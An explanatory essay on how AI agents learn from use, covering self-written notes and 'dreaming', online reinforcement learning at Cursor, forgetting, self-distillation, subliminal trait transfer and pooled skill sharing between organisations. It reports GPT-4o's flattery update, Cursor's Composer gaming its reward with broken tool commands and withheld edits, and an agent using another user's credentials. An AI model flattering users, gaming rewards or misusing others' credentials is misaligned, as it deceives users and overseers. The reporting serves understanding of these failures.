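An agent can also keep its own notes as it works, without a specialist or a separate system to check them. But it has to decide what to write down before it knows what will be useful later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced dreaming, a process that reviews past sessions and stored notes to find patterns and improve the notes. Each run can read one memory store and up to 100 sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. The run writes a new store and leaves the old one intact.

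Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) then studied the notes and the dreaming separately. One experiment used a task from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over a series of problems. Claude answers questions by querying a database. After each answer, it is told the correct one and can write a note. The next question starts in a new session, so only the notes carry over.

Notes raised average scores a lot, according to Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838, Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, and the older Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82.

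Models differed most in whether they checked their own explanations. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why an answer had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, guessing the cause, testing the guess and writing a rule for later questions. In most entries, it also stated how it knew the rule was right.

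Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, but an instruction to read them and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Stronger models needed only to know that the notes folder existed. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of the notes. In Patel's saxophone analogy, each student also leaves behind only an account of what went wrong.

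Anthropic also compared how two models took notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, where a player earns badges for progress. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, while Fable 5 had written ten files and won four. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report, says Sonnet's notes were almost a million characters long and Fable's about 43,000.

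Sonnet made a file for nearly every battle, object and character. These files went out of date as the game changed, and Sonnet spent more and more time on them. At one point it used 17 steps to create six files and delete nine, without making a move in the game. Fable wrote down only what it could not see on the screen later, such as plans and rules it had worked out.

This describes useful notes well, but it is poor evidence that the notes produced the extra badges. Fable is a much newer and stronger model, and it might have won more badges than Sonnet even without notes. Thomas also points out, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, that the comparison covers only one game per model and comes from the company that makes both models. A fairer test would have been to give Fable's notes to Sonnet.

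One of Fable's rules shows how easily a bad lesson can look like a good one. Fable had failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, which is usually easy to catch. It then changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once, and wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. But catching depends heavily on luck in this game, and the next throw might have worked anyway.

### Correcting a false note

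Dreaming can correct some kinds of mistakes. In another Pokémon game, Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east. It used a building near the entrance as a landmark but wrote that the building was on the east side, so when it came out of the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell down the same ledge three times, walked back to an earlier town and never reached the city on the far side.

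Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the false note. Claude compared its notes with the record of the session, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and, according to Qubit, reached the city in a little under 2,000 steps. This is again one example, but the cause is unusually clear because the two attempts started from the same notes apart from the correction.

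The method worked because the session record contradicted the note. It would probably not have caught the Magikarp rule, since the record shows that Claude changed its timing and then succeeded. To find out whether the timing mattered, Claude would have to throw more balls with both the old timing and the new. Rereading the record would not help the support agent either if it always corrects the tax profile and resets the account in one visit.

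### Organising what the notes contain

Dreaming can also organise a large body of material, which is relevant to finding one useful file among thousands. Anthropic had Opus 5 build a wiki from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. It then asked 25 questions about the files. 机器之心 reports that answers based only on the wiki met 13 per cent of the marking criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48 per cent after 128. Search alone reached 53 per cent, and search with the wiki reached 61 per cent.

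The wiki helped more when an answer had to combine several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87 per cent with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. The wiki made little difference in a legal task where single files usually contained what was needed. In another case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 203 kilobytes, so it had not summarised them.

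In a simulated company purchase, several agents working on one wiki also overwrote one another's entries in a shared table of contract terms. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then studied the failures and changed its own instructions so that a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. The next brief covered more of the facts.

Anthropic suggests putting the most useful notes at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't need to search for them or know they exist. Claude Code does this with the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index that points to other files. A support company could put the tax rule there and be sure every agent had read it. But there is little room, and agents follow long instructions less reliably. A false note there would also reach every session.

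### Notes after feedback and skills before it

Anthropic's results seem at first to contradict SkillsBench, because Claude did better with notes it wrote for itself in Anthropic's study but worse with skills it wrote for itself in SkillsBench. Better models don't fully explain the difference, since Opus 4.7 was tested in both. It lost 8.1 points with its own skills on SkillsBench, but its own notes clearly helped it on CL-Bench.

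Feedback is the most likely reason for the difference. On CL-Bench, Claude saw the correct answer after every question and could see where it had gone wrong. On SkillsBench, it wrote its files before attempting the task. WikiSkill supports this explanation, since its agents also learned from graded attempts and wrote skills that helped. So the SkillsBench result still applies to models that write down what they already believe, but it is weak evidence about models that have had a chance to learn.

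Another difference, besides feedback, is that all the CL-Bench questions in a series concern the same database, so part of the gain may come from remembering where things are in it. Opus 5's notes even included the answers to earlier questions. Knowing which table holds customers' addresses wouldn't help at another company, but a habit of checking whether two tables count customers in the same way might help anywhere. An average score on one database doesn't show how much of the gain came from each kind of knowledge.

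To settle the matter, researchers would have to combine the two kinds of study. They could take a field such as billing support and collect a few hundred related tasks, with results that a program can check. A model would practise on some of the tasks, see its results and write a skill. Specialists would write their own skill for the same field. Fresh instances would then attempt new tasks under four conditions:

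- with no skill;
- with a skill that the model wrote before any practice;
- with the skill that it wrote after practice and feedback;
- with the specialists' skill.

If feedback matters most, the skill the model writes after practice should be much better than the one it wrote before. Whether the model can replace the specialists depends on how close its later skill comes to theirs. The researchers should first put each skill in the context window, so that a file the model never opened isn't counted as bad advice. Later they could put the skills in a large collection where the model has to find them. They should also include the cost of practice, because paying an expert to write three good pages in an afternoon may be cheaper than running thousands of graded attempts.

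Some of the new tasks should come from a different company's billing system. Others should separate the real condition from the features that usually accompany it, as with a customer who moved abroad but kept his phone number.

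## Whether lessons from use can be trained into the weights

All instances of a version share its weights, so a lesson trained into them reaches every new request once the developer releases the update, and no agent has to find or open a file. A mistake spreads just as fast. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

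The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main reward, which had been holding the flattery back. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company's usual evaluations and small user tests showed no problems. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but no test checked specifically for flattery.

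Somebody can delete a false sentence from a skill file, but weights contain no sentences to delete, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Doing so presumably also removed anything the update had improved. A developer that changes the weights often also has to repeat its tests each time. Transformer quotes a warning from computer scientist Yejin Choi that once a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

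### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has nevertheless made frequent weight updates routine. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing if it stays silent. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the average reward for making the suggestion is

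0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give these steps:

1. Programmers work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
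2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, in case the model has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours. Cursor checked the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users took part, or whether these are relative changes. If they are, a survival rate of 80 per cent for edits would have risen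 to about 82 per cent.

Composer also learned ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor at first left out training examples in which Composer sent a broken command to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer learned to send broken commands when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it the penalty. Cursor then started counting broken commands as failures.

The other trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. A careful programmer also asks when instructions are unclear, but Composer edited less and less often until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

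### Better judgment or happier users

Cursor's figures show that its users liked the retrained models better. They are weaker evidence that the models learned programmers' rules of thumb.

Tab's new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Tab learned from use when not to make a suggestion, which is a useful rule of thumb, but these figures don't show that it learned anything new about code.

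Composer's results have several possible explanations. An edit may survive because it is right or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. Users may complain less because the code is better, the model explains itself more pleasantly, or it answers faster. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, which describes a later version, lists communication style among the improvements and notes that existing benchmarks don't measure it well. Communication style is worth improving, but it isn't programming expertise.

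OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Composer has a similar weakness. The user's feedback usually comes within an hour of an edit, so training does not penalize a design that makes the program hard to change next year. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will then judge finished work.

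The support agent would have the same problem if it were rewarded when customers didn't write back, because it could earn the reward by convincing them that everything was fixed. A successful next payment would be a better test. Cursor could check how many bugs appear months later, or have experienced programmers review edits without knowing which version wrote them.

Rare lessons would also have little effect on such an update, because Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and that they need large batches of data to make progress.

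### Why new training erases old abilities

A model's abilities share weights, so training an agent to check tax profiles may change weights that it also uses to write French. If the new training material contains no French, nothing in the process corrects the damage. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

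Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more a model has learned, the more old material it has to rehearse. They tested an alternative at Meta, changing only a few weights that the model seldom uses for anything else.

They replaced one layer of a model with a pool of a million memory slots, each a small group of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a few of these slots for each token. To decide which slots to change for a new piece of text, the method gives each slot a score:

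score = share of the new text's lookups × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1)]

*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in the main experiments), and *b* is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot receives 2 per cent of the lookups and was used in 9 of the 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.09. Another slot receives 5 per cent of the lookups but was used in every batch, so its score is zero. The second slot probably does something general, such as grammar, and the method does not change it.

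Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion weights. They reworded each fact many times and changed only 500 slots at each step. They then measured how far scores had fallen on a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Fall in score on other questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all weights | 89 |
| Training an adapter | 71 |
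| Training selected memory slots | 11 |

A comparison model that had barely changed in training scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on these questions, so the percentages measure the loss of a small amount of knowledge.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* required a model built with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added the slots to models that had already been trained and again found little forgetting, whereas ordinary training taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

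Both papers tested facts, which are probably the easiest case. One was that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. Any question about this fact will mention the cat or the programme, so the model will tend to use the same slots. But a model has to recall a heuristic in situations that may share no words with the ones it came from. Lin and colleagues want agents to learn programming from experience in this way, but have not tested it.

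### Learning from the model's own answers

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model forgets less when it learns a new skill from answers it wrote itself. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers somebody else wrote, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards given to its own answers.

Researchers trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and kept almost all their other abilities. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but damaged the other abilities, most when the new task was mathematics.

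A smaller experiment suggests why. A network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that before training it answers "4" to such an image with probability 0.8 and "0" with probability 0.2. Both answers are correct, so reinforcement learning has no reason to change anything. Supervised training on labels that call every even image "0" might shift the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. The network is no more accurate than before, but it has changed a lot. The researchers measured such changes with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the possible answers *y*:

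KL = Σ *P*old(*y*) × log[*P*old(*y*) / *P*new(*y*)]

It is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Here it is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36.

This number, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a network forgot about other things, with an *R*² of 0.96 in the digit experiment and 0.71 for the language models. How much the weights had changed was a much poorer predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the network's answers least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to help because it keeps the model close to its old answers, and other methods that do so should help too.

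Cursor's short loop has this advantage, since it lets Composer train almost entirely on its own recent answers. But a release every five hours means more than 140 a month, and many small changes could still add up to a large one. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their rule holds for the largest models.

### Turning an example into a change of weights

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and an expert's records often contain only what she did. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such records without a score. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and in self-distillation both are the same model with different information. For the support agent, it would work like this:

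1. The "student" copy sees a customer's request and writes an answer.
2. The "teacher" copy sees the same request together with the way the expert handled it.
3. At each word of the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student gradually learns to answer as if the expert's example were in its context window. In effect, the method moves the lesson into the weights, while the student still learns from its own answers.

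Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn: chemistry questions, the use of software tools and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised training, it began to lose each skill as soon as it moved on. In a separate test, a model learned about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its original training:

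| Method | Answers with every detail correct (%) | Indirect questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training, but given the right article for each question | 91 | 100 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Further training on the articles alone | 9 | 7 |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. Self-distillation did nearly as well as giving the model the article, which is impressive for learning in the weights. But giving the model the text still worked slightly better for facts, provided the system could find the right page.

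The method uses about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised training and takes four times as long. It relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context window, which larger models do better. It beat supervised training by seven points with 14 billion weights and by four with 7 billion, but did worse with 3 billion. The student still forgot some of what it knew, and it picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues used only expert examples and leave ordinary user conversations, which are much messier, for later work.

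*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher feedback such as error messages instead of an expert's answer, which would suit an agent learning from its own failures. It reports that this method balanced learning and forgetting better than a standard reinforcement-learning method. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026) describes near-seamless continual learning only as a claim made for these methods, and discusses ways in which they fail.

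Google has tried changing the design of the model itself. In its Nested Learning approach, some weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to protect what the model already knows. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this probably only makes a model forget a little less. The test models had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether they could acquire new skills in real settings.

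### Merging copies that learned separately

All these methods teach a single model. If many copies learn separately, as in Patel's scenario, a developer also has to combine their weights.

A hypothetical model has two weights, both starting at 1. It checks the tax profile of customers who have moved if the first weight is at least 2, and it looks for an expired card if the second is at least 2. Copy A learns the tax lesson by raising the first weight by 2, and copy B learns the card lesson by raising the second weight by 2. If the developer adds both changes to the original weights, the merged model has weights (3, 3) and keeps both lessons. Averaging the changes instead gives (2, 2), which only just meets both thresholds.

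Now suppose copy B works for a company whose billing system has no tax profiles. It learns to stop looking for them, which requires a first weight of 0 or less, so it lowers that weight by 2.

| Case | Change in copy A | Change in copy B | Changes added | Changes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights | (+2, 0) | (0, +2) | (3, 3): both lessons survive | (2, 2): both lessons survive |
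| Same weight | (+2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 1): neither survives | (1, 1): neither survives |

In the second case, both copies were right about their own customers. A model serving both companies would need a conditional rule, such as "check the tax profile if the system has one". Neither copy has learned that rule, and adding or averaging what they learned will not produce it. A model trained on records from both companies could learn it, because the records would include the cases where each answer was right. Cursor does something close to this by combining its users' interactions before calculating a single update.

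Large models have billions of weights that affect one another, so real merges are less predictable than this. Merging could cause problems even if two copies learned the same lesson, because adding both changes would apply it twice.

Memory slots might make it easier to merge what different copies learn. If two copies each changed 500 slots chosen at random from a million, the average overlap would be 0.25 slots, so most pairs of copies would share none. But related lessons, which are the most likely to conflict, would probably use many of the same slots. Lin and colleagues trained one model at a time and did not try merging.

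### Separate weights for each customer

A developer could avoid such conflicts by keeping separate weights for each customer, but this can be very expensive. A computer has to read a model's weights from memory for each token it produces, and it can use one reading for many answers at once only if they all come from the same weights.

Patel roughly estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model like DeepSeek V3, which uses only part of its weights for each token, would need to work on more than 2,400 answers at once to run efficiently. A single user with a private set of weights might need over a hundred times as much computing for each answer. An answer that costs one cent on shared weights would then cost more than a dollar. Large companies have enough traffic to avoid most of this extra cost, but small ones don't.

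The estimate assumes that each customer needs a full set of weights. Adapters would avoid this by letting customers share the main weights. Transformer says an adapter takes up only as much memory as a short phone video but can't handle large changes in skill. An adapter could probably hold the tax rule, but it is much less clear that it could hold what an employee learns in six months. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though it doesn't say whether these would use adapters.

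### Passing lessons on through a model's outputs

Merging also requires models with matching weights. When a developer moves to a new model with a different design, it can't add the old model's changes to the new weights. It can still use distillation, which means having the old model answer many questions and training the new one on the answers. Nobody has to put the lesson into words, but the answers normally have to show it, so a new model will not learn the tax rule from answers about expired cards.

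One strange exception is what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In 2025, they told a model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the numbers never mentioned them. This worked when both models came from the same base model but not, for example, when the first was GPT-4.1 and the second was a Qwen model.

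*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A fondness for cats slightly changes which numbers a model produces, in a way that depends on its weights. Training on those numbers can therefore produce the same fondness in a student model that had the same starting weights. In a different model, the same numbers would be linked to something else or to nothing.

Later work has weakened the claim that the models must share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small models. They counted a student as having learned the preference if it was more likely than every comparison model to name the animal.

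| What teacher and student shared | Students that learned the preference (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a common type of adapter, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

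Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count letters in a text, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. They then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, after removing any about counting or spelling. A fresh copy trained on those answers reached 59.8 per cent, almost half of its teacher's improvement. In an earlier run with different adapters, the student reached 44.1 per cent, while a comparison copy trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent.

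The original model could already count letters a little. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to teach a skill it lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The student learned nothing useful from the teacher's text alone. It had to be trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and even then its predictions explained only 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's.

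These experiments support part of Hinton's argument, since identical copies passed on a skill that nobody had put into words. But this is an inefficient way to share expertise, because training the student on letter counting itself would have worked much better. A copy trained on a model's answers may also learn the model's bad habits, even if every mention of them has been removed. If a support agent had come to blame tax profiles too often, its answers about expired cards might pass on some of that tendency.

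### A test with a rare lesson

Patel's scenario requires a model to learn a rare lesson from a few cases and keep it for months without getting worse at anything else. None of these experiments tested that. Cursor uses billions of tokens for each update, Lin and colleagues taught only facts, and Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills from whole sets of examples.

A direct test could use the tax rule at a company where it matters in one request out of 10,000. Researchers would train the rule into the weights once, from five cases. The developer would then keep updating the model as usual for six months, without any more examples of the rule. At Cursor's pace, that would be more than 800 updates.

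Each month, the researchers would give the model new requests where the rule applies and others where it only seems to apply, such as one about a customer who has moved abroad but whose card has expired. They would also test many of its other abilities. They would compare it with a copy that received the same updates except the lesson, and with another that had the lesson in its instructions.

If the trained model still used the rule correctly after six months and matched its twin on everything else, it would have learned from use in the way Patel means. The copy with written instructions might do just as well on a rule this simple, so the researchers should repeat the test with a skill that is hard to describe, such as recognising a macrophage on one laboratory's slides.

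## Whether lessons can be pooled across users and organisations

Cursor combines the sessions of many programmers, but they all do similar work in the same editor. In Patel's scenario, lessons have to pass between organisations that use different systems, follow different rules and sometimes compete. Suppose 100 companies use the support agent, and its developer wants the tax rule learned at one to reach the other 99.

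Sharing the rule inside the first company is easy because every instance works with the same billing system, follows the same policies and may see the same customers' records. If it is shared with other companies, the rule can conflict with their policies, fail to apply or reveal a secret.

### Conflicts, local rules and secrets

The first company lets its agent correct a tax profile immediately, while a second requires an accountant to approve every change. An agent that applied the whole lesson at the second company would find out why the payment failed, but would then break the company's rules by correcting the profile without approval.

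The second company needs only the part about finding the cause. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system called ShareMem, which pools procedures but keeps each user's preferences separate. A shared procedure can specify which preference to look up, such as who may change a tax profile, and the agent finds the answer in its own user's memory. On a web navigation test with four models, agents got an average of 46.5 per cent of steps right with shared procedures, 43.3 per cent when they learned only from their own user, and 36.0 per cent with no memory. No agent had any experience of the website in its own user's history, and sharing should help most in that situation.

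Sharing users' preferences as well as procedures made the results worse. In a programming test, Google's Gemma model scored 56.9 out of 100 with only its own user's preferences and 57.6 with shared procedures. Its score fell to about 50 when it could also see other users' preferences, even though the system labelled these as somebody else's. The other three models' scores also fell, but by less.

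A rule can also be wrong outside the organisation where an agent learned it. Suppose a third company deliberately keeps a customer's old tax profile until the end of the month in which he moves. An agent that updated the profile early would cause the failures it was trying to prevent. Nobody at the first company could have written this exception into the rule, because it never came up there.

Pooling lessons could also expose secrets. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns good settings from one scientist's crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and disclose unpublished work. The tax rule could leak in the same way. If it mentions customers who moved to Brazil, a condition it needs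 to be useful, it could reveal that the company sells there before the company has announced it.

A leak between users can go unnoticed when the agent still completes its task. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents that keep several people's passwords and access tokens in one memory. In 29 runs, the agent used another user's token and passed the official check of its work, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have recorded all 29 as successes. This happened mainly when the memory held none of the user's own credentials for an app and just one of somebody else's, worded as if it belonged to the user. The main factor was whether the memory linked each credential to its owner.

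### SkillClaw pools whole sessions

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system from Alibaba that turns many users' sessions into shared skill files. It repeats the same cycle every day:

1. Users' agents work with the current skills. The system records each request, the agent's actions, any error messages and the final answer, and uploads them to a central store.
2. It groups the sessions by the skills that the agents used, and puts sessions without any skill in a separate group.
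3. A central agent compares the successes and failures in each group. It then edits the skill, writes a new one or leaves things as they are. It is supposed to preserve whatever worked in the successful sessions.
4. Overnight, the system runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, using computers that users have left idle. A model compares the results.
5. If the new version did better, all agents receive it the next morning. Otherwise they keep the old one.

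Pooling helps with the third step because one user rarely provides enough cases to tell a general lesson from a coincidence. If the tax rule works at 30 companies and fails at two, the central agent can look for what those two have in common. The fourth step would need to change if lessons were pooled between companies, because otherwise one company's customer requests might run on another's computers.

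Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days on WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 tasks in six categories. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, did the users' work, edited the skills and judged the edits. The researchers reported four of the six categories:

| Category | Day 1 (%) | Day 6 (%) | Gain (points) | Nights with an accepted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0 | 60.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
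| Search and retrieval | 22.7 | 34.6 | 11.8 | 1 |
| Creative work | 11.6 | 21.8 | 10.2 | 1 |
| Safety | 24.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 3 |

Some of these gains probably did not come from learning. The researchers carried forward the best result so far, so a score could rise but not fall. In the safety category, three nights of accepted edits left the score at 24 per cent. It rose to 32 per cent after a night when no skill changed, because a repeat test of the same skills gave a higher result. The last 4.5 points gained in search and retrieval also came from a repeat test of unchanged skills.

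The other gains did follow an edit, but Ma and colleagues didn't test eight users who pooled their sessions against one user who learned alone, so the experiment can't show how much the pooling contributed. They describe the experiment as small-scale.

Most of the accepted edits were practical advice about the test environment, such as checking that an input file exists before reading it. In a smaller test, a skill that recorded how and where to save a report raised the score on that request from 28.3 to 100 per cent. The score for picking out deadlines, a task that Ma and colleagues think depends more on reasoning, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0 per cent. Advice about files helps anyone who works on the same system, but it may be useless to a company that keeps its files elsewhere. The eight users also shared one benchmark, so they had no trade secrets to protect or conflicting policies to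 reconcile.

### FedSkillGit leaves the records where they are

Many companies would refuse to upload complete sessions to a server that their competitors also use. In the system that Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedSkillGit*, propose, each participant keeps its records and sends only suggested changes to a common skill file. The name refers to Git, a program that software developers use to track and merge one another's edits. One round works like this:

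1. A server sends the current skill to some of the participants.
2. Each runs its own tasks with the skill, and a model studies the failures. It proposes a few changes to named rules and summarises what went wrong.
3. A second model replaces names, identifiers and other private details with placeholders.
4. A check compares the text with a list of the participant's private values. If it finds one, the text goes back for more cleaning.
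5. The server removes duplicates and merges the remaining changes into a candidate skill. It also updates a record of past failures and rejected ideas, so that nobody proposes them again.
6. Every participant tries the candidate on its own test tasks and reports only the success rate. The server publishes the new version if the overall score is no lower than before.

Lan and colleagues tested this with ten participants, three of them active in each round. The participants were portions of three question sets, not real companies. One set required web-style question answering, one research-level mathematics and one reading documents. With three models, that gave nine combinations, and these are the averages across them:

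| How the skill develops | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skill | 59.7 |
| Each participant learns alone | 63.6 |
| Participants merge finished skills once | 64.4 |
| FedSkillGit | 67.8 |
| One learner has everyone's records | 68.9 |

FedSkillGit beat learning alone in all nine combinations, by 1.6 to 10.1 points. This is better evidence for pooling than SkillClaw's because it includes a comparison with participants who learned alone. Sharing written changes also seems to give most of the benefit of sharing the full records. In the median combination, FedSkillGit scored only 0.8 points below the learner with everyone's records.

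The privacy filter is less reassuring. After a model had tried to remove everything private, 81 per cent of contributions passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 33 per cent without this cleaning. Almost a fifth still contained something from the list of private values. The check caught those, but it can't catch a secret that isn't on the list. The list would probably include a customer's name, but probably not the fact that an organisation has customers in Brazil.

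Disagreement between participants also slowed the process. The skill stopped improving after five rounds with ten participants, and after nine with 100. Lan and colleagues explain that the early rounds fix problems everyone has, leaving the failures on which participants disagree.

Judging a change by its overall score can hide these disagreements. If a change raises success by two points at nine companies and lowers it by 15 at the tenth, the average rises by 0.3 points, so the server publishes it. Lan and colleagues suggest a common core of rules with a separate layer for each participant, which would let the tenth company keep its old rule. They haven't built this yet.

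### What providers may learn from customers

A provider can pool only the sessions that customers let it use, however good its method is, and the two leading providers treat individuals' sessions very differently from those of businesses.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. It does not train on business customers' data, or on what developers send through its API, unless they opt in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* applies the same opt-in default to its products for schools, teachers and healthcare.

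Anthropic's rules are similar. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic may use their chats and programming sessions to improve future models. Under *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but a business can allow training by joining the Development Partner Program. When an employee presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic also receives the whole conversation, which it may train on after removing the link to the user and the customer. The employer can switch the button off.

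The support agent runs under a business contract, so by default none of the 100 companies' sessions would be used for training. Much of the accounting and legal work in Patel's scenario is probably done under similar contracts.

A provider could also share lessons between customers through a memory store, without any training. Anthropic regards a business customer as the "controller" of its users' data, so the customer decides how Anthropic may use that data. OpenAI promises organisations that their data will remain confidential and their own. Both commitments cover data in general, not memory specifically, but they seem to make it hard for a provider to use one company's notes in another's sessions without permission. A company can share whatever it likes among its own agents.

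Patel expects AI laboratories to push for more access to customers' data once models can learn from use. He suggests on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they might subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, or withhold the best models from those who refuse. A company whose agent has learned something its competitors don't know would still have a good reason to refuse.

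### Harmful contributions

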